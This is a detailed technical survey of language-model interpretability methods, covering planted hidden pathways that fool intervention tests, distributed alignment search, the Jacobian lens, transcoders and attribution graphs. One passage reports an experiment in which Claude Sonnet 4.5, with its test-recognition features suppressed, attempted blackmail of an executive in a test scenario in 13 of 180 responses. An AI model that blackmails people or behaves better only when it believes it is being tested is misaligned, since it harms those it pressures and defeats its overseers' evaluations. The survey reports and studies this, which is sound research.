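The planted pathways came in four kinds. The first consisted of new units, the second took over one existing neuron, and the third was spread over 64 existing neurons. When active, these three pushed individual units outside their natural range. The fourth was spread over 128 neurons and limited so that each neuron stayed within its natural range and only their combination was unusual.

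Liu and Chen tested these altered models on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". After intervening on an altered model, they switched off the planted pathways. If a successful intervention then no longer gave the intended answer, it had worked through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total, including those on the unmodified models.

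Liu and Chen first tried to identify false successes by the edited state's distance from natural states. On the gender task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so false successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much states naturally vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. This is a problem for *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library that labels a patch as pernicious if it has a large Mahalanobis distance and a large effect.

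Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They recorded the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that gave the same answer, repeated the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared:

score = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / typical natural |LD|

LD is the logit difference after the intervention, and LD_clamped is its value with the neurons held in range. The score can be computed without knowing the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that push single units out of range, it identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model.

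For pathways of the kind that stays in range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the neurons' joint activity towards nearby natural patterns before clamping raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but on gender left it at 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No version of the test is reliable against these pathways.

Clamping can also hide a false success by restoring the values that neurons have in natural runs. Suppose two later neurons copied h1 and h3 in the three-number example. After the false swap they would be −1 and +1, and the output would be plural. In natural plural runs they are always +1 and 0, so clamping would set them to those values, y would stay at +2, and nothing would seem to depend on h3. This problem matters less when a neuron's ranges for the two answers overlap. Liu and Chen's stricter version,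 which clamps only neurons that are almost never active, would avoid it here, but it fails when a pathway uses neurons that are often active.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table gives the share of DAS's successes in which these pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference. Each range covers the three kinds of pathway that are visible in single units.

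| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

This answers the question that the exchange between Makelov's and Wu's teams left open. If a hidden pathway is easier to use than the natural mechanism, DAS will often use that pathway, and high accuracy is then not evidence about the natural mechanism. The low figures for agreement in GPT-2 fit this explanation, since the natural signal is strong there.

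In GPT-2, they added to DAS a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the gender task, this cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't solve the problem for a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the state's 32 main directions of variation or the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model. On gender, at least 92% of the restricted version's remaining successes with the three visible kinds of pathway still relied on those pathways.

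Planted pathways show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For ordinary patching, average differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and no successes were suspicious in Qwen.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. With only one main direction and the usual DAS direction barred, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement (about 32%) were suspicious. With four main directions barred, 47 of 155 (about 30%) were suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction barred, none of 2,232 successes across three tasks was suspicious. These successes probably came from parts of the natural signal outside the barred directions, as Wu and colleagues' view would suggest.

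The suspicious cases in Qwen involve normally active neurons that the edit pushed out of range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because later layers may compensate for the clamping and distort the score. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of false successes when the pathway was visible in single units but at most 2.6% when it stayed in range.

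### When every algorithm fits

DAS uses a rotation, but causal abstraction itself allows any reversible map between the state and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for the same task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
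- different inputs always produce different states;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's variables in order;
- the network solves the task.

A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no natural input produces. An unrestricted map can translate that combination back into any state, including one that gives the predicted answer, so the map can in effect be a lookup table that contains the answers.

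Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. A flexible nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map's accuracy stayed closer to the model's own performance during training, and came near 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

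Restricting the map to a rotation or another linear function makes passing the test somewhat informative, because the map can no longer send each new combination wherever the test requires. Linear maps also suit heads and neurons, for the same reason that linear probes do. But they can miss variables that a network does use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and advise deciding case by case.

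A second restriction is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training inputs. When the training and test prompts used different names, the nonlinear map had low accuracy on the test prompts, as expected if it were close to a lookup table. However, this kind of test doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still had its effect.

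A linear map doesn't guarantee that the variable is real either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights. A direction that combines this neuron with the model's real signal for grammatical number can make the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb is "is" or "are". They found similar false variables in real models, on agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Unlike h3, the direction that changes the output is one the model uses on ordinary text, so a search for unusual activity in later layers could miss the problem. Running the imaginary model normally would expose the false variable, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman", unless the test sentences mentioned women only in the plural.

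A convincing result therefore also needs evidence of how the model normally writes the signal into the subspace and reads it out. Makelov and colleagues provide this for their residual-stream direction. The inhibition heads write to it on ordinary prompts, and 91% of its length lies in the subspace that the mover heads' queries read, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

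## Measuring downstream sensitivity with gradients

Swapping states tests one component or direction at a time, but a state has hundreds of dimensions or more. Gradients estimate, for all directions at once, how the network would respond to a small change.

### The Jacobian

Let z be anything the network computes after the state h, such as a head's query, a later state or the logits. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives J_ij = ∂z_i/∂h_j. For a small change δ,

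z(h + δ) ≈ z(h) + Jδ

If v_k is one of J's input directions and s_k is its singular value, a small step of length ε along v_k changes z by a vector of length ε·s_k. The later computation therefore responds most to the directions with the largest singular values. For a single linear reader, J is its weight matrix. For a quantity many layers later, J accounts for every path through attention, MLPs and normalisation, which products of weight matrices can't do. However, J describes the network at only one state and may be quite different on another input.

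When z is a single number, J has one row, the gradient. In the three-number example, the gradient of y is (2, 0, 4) at every state, which ranks h3 first although h3 never varies. Multiplying it entry by entry by the natural difference between plural and singular, (2, 2, 0), gives

(4, 0, 0)

This is exactly how much y changes when a researcher swaps each number separately.

### Attribution patching

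Attribution patching uses the same multiplication to approximate activation patching. If m is the logit difference, the estimated effect of copying a component's output from one run into another is

estimate = (h_source − h_base) · ∇m(h_base)

Activation patching needs a new run for every component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and a researcher may want to test each one at every position. Attribution patching needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every component at once.

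The estimate is exact for the three-number reader because that reader is linear. Suppose its output instead passes through a ReLU, so that it is 2 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. In the singular run, y is −2 and the gradient is zero, so attribution patching estimates that h1 has no effect, although copying h1 from the plural run would raise the output by 2. In the plural run, the gradient for h1 is 2 and the difference is −2, so the estimate is −4, but the output can fall by only 2. The same happens wherever a network saturates, for example when a head already gives nearly all of its attention to one token. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two states reduces the error. Here the gradient is zero for half of the way and 2 for the other half, so the average is 1 and the estimate is 2, which is correct. Each point requires an extra forward and backward pass.

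A variant called relevance patching changes the backward pass by replacing the gradient with a coefficient computed by treating some nonlinear steps, such as the divisor in layer normalisation, as constants (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026, *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*). This adds almost no computation.

### How few directions matter

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied why some directions that represent a concept are good for steering a model and others aren't. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits and p the model's next-token probabilities. They defined

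G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J,  capacity(v) = √(vᵀGv)

Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes caused by a small step along v, with each token weighted by its probability. A direction has almost no capacity if it raises all logits equally or raises only those of very improbable tokens. For a step of size α, the predicted KL divergence between the old and new outputs is α²vᵀGv/2. This prediction closely matched the effect of real interventions along random directions.

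Sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of G, the effective number of directions is (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², which equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Its median ranged from 23 to 47 across the four models, about 1% of the stream's width. It was lowest in early layers (8 to 13) and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

Mean-difference directions for a concept had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and 26.4% more than linear probes. But they are still far less sensitive than the most sensitive directions. In Gemma-2-9B, whose states have 3,584 dimensions, an effective number of 25 implies that the most sensitive direction has at least √(3584/25) ≈ 12 times the capacity of a typical random one.

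High capacity doesn't make a direction promote the intended concept. If r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others, the change in their total probability is approximately

σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

The first factor is capacity. The second is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain, and the third measures whether the step favours those tokens over others. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84%, and a low second factor cut it by 95%. A low third factor could make steering suppress the concept. Shafran and Geva added a direction for "green" at different positions in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the last position, but the correlation was 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect on the probability of "green" was 3.2 times as large at the word "green"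 as at the last position.

The best direction for a concept also depended on the context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In most of the models, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity over the training texts. These probes had a median steering score 17% higher than that of ordinary probes in Llama and 118% higher in Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as simple mean differences.

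This usefully improves control, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses these directions. In the three-number example, the only direction with any capacity is (1, 0, 2)/√5. Because h3 is always zero on natural sentences, a probe restricted to this direction classifies all of them correctly. Steering along it changes the verb easily, but four fifths of the effect comes through h3.

### Dictionaries trained on their downstream effect

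Researchers had already tried to build this kind of sensitivity into sparse autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct the state, so h2 counts as much as h1. In 2024, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end sparse autoencoders, which learn to preserve the model's output instead. During training, the model continues from the reconstruction ĥ, and the loss is

KL(output from h ‖ output from ĥ) + sparsity penalty

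These autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active features, but reconstructed the state much less accurately. That matters in the three-number example, where the reconstruction (0, 0, ½) gives y = +2. This loss would score it as a perfect copy of the plural state, although it produces that output entirely through the dormant pathway. Braun and colleagues also trained a version that penalises errors in the states of later layers. This version kept most of the benefit and followed the model's normal computation more closely.

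Gradient sparse autoencoders (November 2024) still learn to reconstruct the state, but use gradients to help choose which k features to keep. A feature with a modest activation can then replace a stronger one that hardly affects the output. This preserves the model's performance better, but the selected features aren't necessarily the ones that reconstruct the state most accurately.

### The Jacobian lens

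All these gradients belong to particular inputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged Jacobians over many texts to find which words a state generally makes a model more likely to say. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. In practice they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier. Each sequence requires one backward pass for every dimension of the stream, but researchers compute J_ℓ only once per model. To read a state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

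lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the state, called that token's lens vector.

Averaging separates a model's general disposition from its use of a concept in one context. For example, slightly strengthening a state's representation of France makes "Paris" more likely when the prompt is about the capital, and "French" more likely when it is about the language. These effects differ between prompts, so they shrink in the average. Effects that many contexts share remain, such as making the model more likely to mention France at some point. Ten sequences were enough to outperform two older methods, and more data helped only modestly.

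The older methods are the logit lens, which skips J_ℓ and applies the unembedding directly, and the tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained to predict the model's final output. On a question whose answer is "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and the logit lens missed the first of these steps. Across six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered that concept most often. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, as we would expect, since it isn't designed for that.

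A trained map and an averaged gradient can differ completely. Trained like the earlier least-squares probe, a map from the three-number states to y would be (1, 1, 0). The averaged gradient is (2, 0, 4), which ignores h2 but includes the dormant pathway. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show when the two agree. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction, and f is the remaining computation, then

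E[J] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope. The three-number states violate both conditions, since they take only two values and never vary along h3.

### How widely lens vectors connect to later weights

If many later components read the lens vectors, their weights should respond more strongly to these vectors than to other directions. Gurnee and colleagues first tested this on MLPs. They fed unit vectors into the next layer's MLP and measured the gain, which is the length of the output divided by the median length for random directions. For lens vectors, the gain was about 1 in the first third of the model, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. For the output directions of neurons in the preceding layer, it stayed near 1 throughout. Blank and colleagues repeated the comparison in Qwen3.6-27B, where MLPs in the later part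 of the middle layers also amplified lens vectors more than neuron outputs.

Some of this gain comes from how the lens vectors are defined. The lens vector for a token is J_ℓᵀw, where w is the token's row in W_U. It is therefore biased towards directions that later layers, including the next MLP, amplify. Neuron outputs and random directions don't have this bias. A stricter baseline would replace w with a random vector and keep J_ℓ.

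A second comparison is less exposed to this problem. Gurnee and colleagues sorted sparse-autoencoder features into six groups by how sharply each feature pointed to a few tokens under the lens, regardless of how strongly. They took 2,000 features from each group and, for each neuron, found the feature that best matched its input weights. If the matches were spread evenly, each group would receive about 17%. In the early middle layers, the sharpest group received up to 42%, and the least sharp group received 6%. The neurons' output weights also matched sharper features more often, and this effect peaked in later layers.

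The attention analysis selected the best 1% of heads in the middle layers, based on how well their value and output matrices amplify lens vectors and keep them distinguishable from one another. The same search was repeated for neuron outputs, three groups of autoencoder features and a randomly rotated copy of the lens vectors. The rotated copy is a good control because it keeps the angles between the vectors and changes only how they line up with the weights. Heads selected for the lens vectors scored clearly higher than those selected for any other set. Queries and keys responded to lens vectors less strongly than values and outputs did, so the heads seem to move this information more than they use it to determine where to attend.

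The effects of deleting the selected heads support that interpretation. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after deleting random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In another test, the researchers added a concept's lens vector to the model's states on the user's message and asked the model which thought it had detected. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with all heads intact and in 9% without the selected heads.

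### Swapping and suppressing lens vectors

Wide connections still don't show that the model uses a concept on a given prompt. To test that, the researchers exchanged two concepts within the state. If V has the lens vectors of the two tokens as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, they computed

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where c_swapped is c with its two entries exchanged. Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

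Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal states changed its answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier in the model than swapping the answer did, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the effect did not come from the vector for "spider" containing some of the answer "8".

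One swap can also change several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across four categories, 76 of 192 swaps put the predicted answer first, including 42 of the 48 country swaps but none of the number swaps.

The researchers also found concepts that appeared in the lens but that the model didn't use for a task. They gave the model passages in Spanish and had it name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all three tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the model depended on this representation of the language only in the first two tasks.

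Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the lens vectors more generally by removing the ten most active ones at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification was essentially unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

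These results show that the lens vectors are much more than a readable copy like h2. They don't rule out a contribution from a pathway like h3, because a swap along an averaged gradient can act through such a pathway. In the three-number example, the lens vector is (2, 0, 4). Replacing a plural state's component along this vector with a singular state's component gives (0.6, 1, −0.8) and y = −2, the right answer for a singular subject, but 80% of the change in y comes through h3. Liu and Chen's test, which holds later neurons within their natural range, could help check for such a contribution in a real model.

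In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive in a test scenario and removed lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model explicitly called the situation a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may have blackmailed because it no longer recognised the test. But removing these vectors also makes the words themselves harder to write, and the absence of statements such as "this is a test" from the model's reasoning could also explain the increase, because the model continues from what it has already written.

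### Limits and objections

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues report that some of its lists make no sense to them, and Barez and colleagues add that in the last layers the lens mostly repeats the model's output.

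As a partial solution for longer words, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states just before a word would appear, subtracted the average for all words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance of the states. This is essentially a least-squares probe. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, these vectors sometimes showed the final answer too early.

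The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers contain no concepts of this kind or the lens fails to find them. Blank and colleagues provide good evidence that the lens misses at least some of them. Their R-lens averages the coefficients from relevance patching instead of ordinary gradients. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, and the Jacobian lens showed it by layer 14. Removing the R-lens vectors for such concepts usually reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens vectors, even when the researchers removed them only from the first half of the layers in most models. The removal results come from 30 questions, and the R-lens had no advantage in recovering concepts in the smallest models they tested.

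Yan and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the averaged linear map had the largest error in early layers, where more nonlinear computation remains, and that a few pairs of positions dominate the average. Most of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, or include one of a few positions that strongly affect many others or are strongly affected by them. Using only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the lens, so the plain average includes a lot of noise and doesn't represent all contexts equally.

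Shafran and Geva's results suggest a more basic limit, which is that no single vector can be the best one everywhere if the best direction for promoting a concept changes this much between contexts. The lens can still find the part that contexts share, but a failed swap doesn't show that the model isn't using the concept.

It is also unclear how well the method works in small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. Poor prediction of the next token is expected, since the Jacobian lens was also worst at this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the post reports that it also did worse than the logit lens on a task where it should have done better. The small sample is unlikely to be the main cause, because increasing it from 30 to 150 sequences made almost no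 difference, and ten sequences were enough in the larger model.

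## Tracing connections between learned features

The Jacobian lens lists the concepts in a state, but it doesn't show how one concept leads to the next. Showing that requires measuring how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later layer. Many of the paths between features pass through MLPs, whose effect can't be written as a fixed matrix.

### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

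Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this problem by replacing the MLP itself. They trained transcoders, which are wider MLPs with few active units that imitate the original MLP's output. If x is the MLP's input, then

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  output = W_dec z + b_dec

A transcoder is trained like a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the MLP's output. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of W_enc, called its encoder vector, is its read direction. When active, the feature adds its column of W_dec, called its decoder vector, to the stream. The researchers examined 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

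Suppose feature s has activation a_s and decoder vector d_s, and a feature t in a later layer has encoder vector r_t. Their direct connection at the same token contributes

a_s × (d_s · r_t)

to the input of t. Only a_s depends on the text. The dot product, called a virtual weight, is the same for every input, so a researcher can study it without running the model. The same trick works for token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one encoder vector from GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token, and the highest scores went to pieces of surnames such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". The feature therefore probably responds to Polish surnames.

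### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this method to whole models in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs.

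Two nonlinear steps still lie between one feature and the next, which are the softmax in attention and the divisor in normalisation. The researchers run the original model on the prompt, save its attention weights and divisors, and treat them as constants. Every route between two features is then a chain of fixed matrices, and the edge from s to t is

edge = a_s × (d_sᵀ P r_t)

where P adds up all the frozen routes, including those through the heads' value and output matrices. (For a cross-layer feature, the edge also adds up the contributions from each layer it writes to.) The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that decides whether t becomes active.

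For example, take "The cups on the table" and a feature at "table" that promotes the word "are". A plural-noun feature at "cups" has an activation of 4. A head at "table" gives "cups" an attention weight of 0.5, and its matrices turn the plural feature's decoder vector into one whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 0.6. A singular-noun feature at "table" has an activation of 2 and a dot product of −0.3 with the target. Ignoring normalisation, the two edges are

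plural: 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2

singular: 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6

The target's input is 0.6, so the target is active if its threshold is below 0.6. Without the plural feature, its input would be −0.6, and the graph predicts that it would switch off. This prediction assumes that the head would still give "cups" half of its attention. If the plural feature also makes the head attend to "cups", removing it would change the attention too, and the graph leaves out that effect.

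### How well the replacement matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues first ran the replacement model on its own, with transcoders in place of every MLP and nothing frozen. Its most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of prompts. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

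The graphs use a corrected version. At each layer and position, the researchers add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's, and this difference becomes an error node. The corrected version matches the original exactly on the prompt being traced, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

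The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

A high score doesn't show that the graph has the right mechanism. A transcoder trained to imitate the reader in the three-number example would get only natural states as input, so it could learn to read h1 + h2. It would then make no errors on any sentence, but its graph would wrongly show h2 helping to choose the verb.

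The researchers therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier feature.

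The researchers also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects on the two models' states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The evidence is therefore better for single links than for long chains. The tests in the case studies were also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and kept attention frozen.

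Part of the mismatch may come from features that don't correspond to anything in the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons they replace. In late layers, roughly half or more of all feature activations came from near-copies of single neurons. These features accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly, as we would expect if they reproduce the MLP's output through a different computation.

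They also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small linear correction. The resulting model's predictions matched the original's more closely than a transcoder model's did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders still did better on common two-word phrases, where the best feature for a phrase was active on it in 76% of cases and the best neuron almost never was.

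### Which features attract a head's attention

Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed can leave out the most interesting part of an explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting the attention score. They used sparse autoencoders to write the state at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the score for the query position t and the key position s gives

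score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with the constant or an error

where i runs over the features at t and j over those at s. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The split is exact, like the earlier one for a single head's output, but its parts now have descriptions.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads respond to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. The researchers tested this by reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

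*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam" in a poem, the head attends to the line break after "dream". Its main query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and its main key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. But its values respond to the line break, and its output makes another line break more likely. So the head uses the rhyme to choose where to attend, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

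The tokens alone may not show why a head attends where it does. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Luger and colleagues also tested this head on 185 sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's own cities. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city listed.

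The method has two important limits. A high score at one position can't fully explain the attention it receives, because the softmax makes positions compete. The feature pairs found on a few examples also don't give a rule for new ones. For example, one head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its features suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but it attended strongly only up to 1986.

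### Finding signals without a dictionary

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for the signals a head responds to without training any features. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head and two tokens it links:

1. Take the singular value decomposition of W_QK, which gives pairs of query and key directions.
2. Split the state at one of the tokens into the outputs of earlier components, and project each output onto each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
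3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, using gradients averaged along a path.
4. Remove the highest-ranked candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The method reports the removed candidates as signals. Repeating the steps for the heads that wrote these signals produces a graph for the whole prompt. The method measures the attention weight after the softmax, so it accounts for competition between positions. It applies rotary position encoding to the states instead of the weights, which gives each head a single W_QK even in models such as Pythia.

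Most of the signals used a single direction, similar to the narrow channels that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 215 connections, compared with 7,086 in the method's previous version. When Franco and colleagues ran the task in several languages, the model often used the same components but different signals, which a list of important heads would not show.

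A small graph may be incomplete, because the method can stop before it reaches a second signal that the head also depends on. Many signals are also hard to describe. The researchers had a language model write a description of each signal and counted the signal as interpretable if a judge matched the description to the signal's strongest examples reliably more often than to random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

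### What activates a feature and what it changes

A feature's encoder determines which texts activate it, but its effects depend on its decoder and on how later components use the decoder's output. A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to stand for "green". Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first had no effect, but suppressing the second changed the answer to "Red". The first feature connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. On a question about the hex value of green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

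Like composition scores, virtual weights can be high even for features that natural text never activates together, so a researcher can't find such connections by simply ranking them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the virtual weight V_st by how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

This reduces the weight of such a pair to zero. Unfortunately it does the same when one feature always keeps the other inactive.

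The post tested whether these connections help predict the effects of steering. It used ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the score was the position of the correct one, from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position |
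|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions did barely better than guessing. The connections helped, but Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

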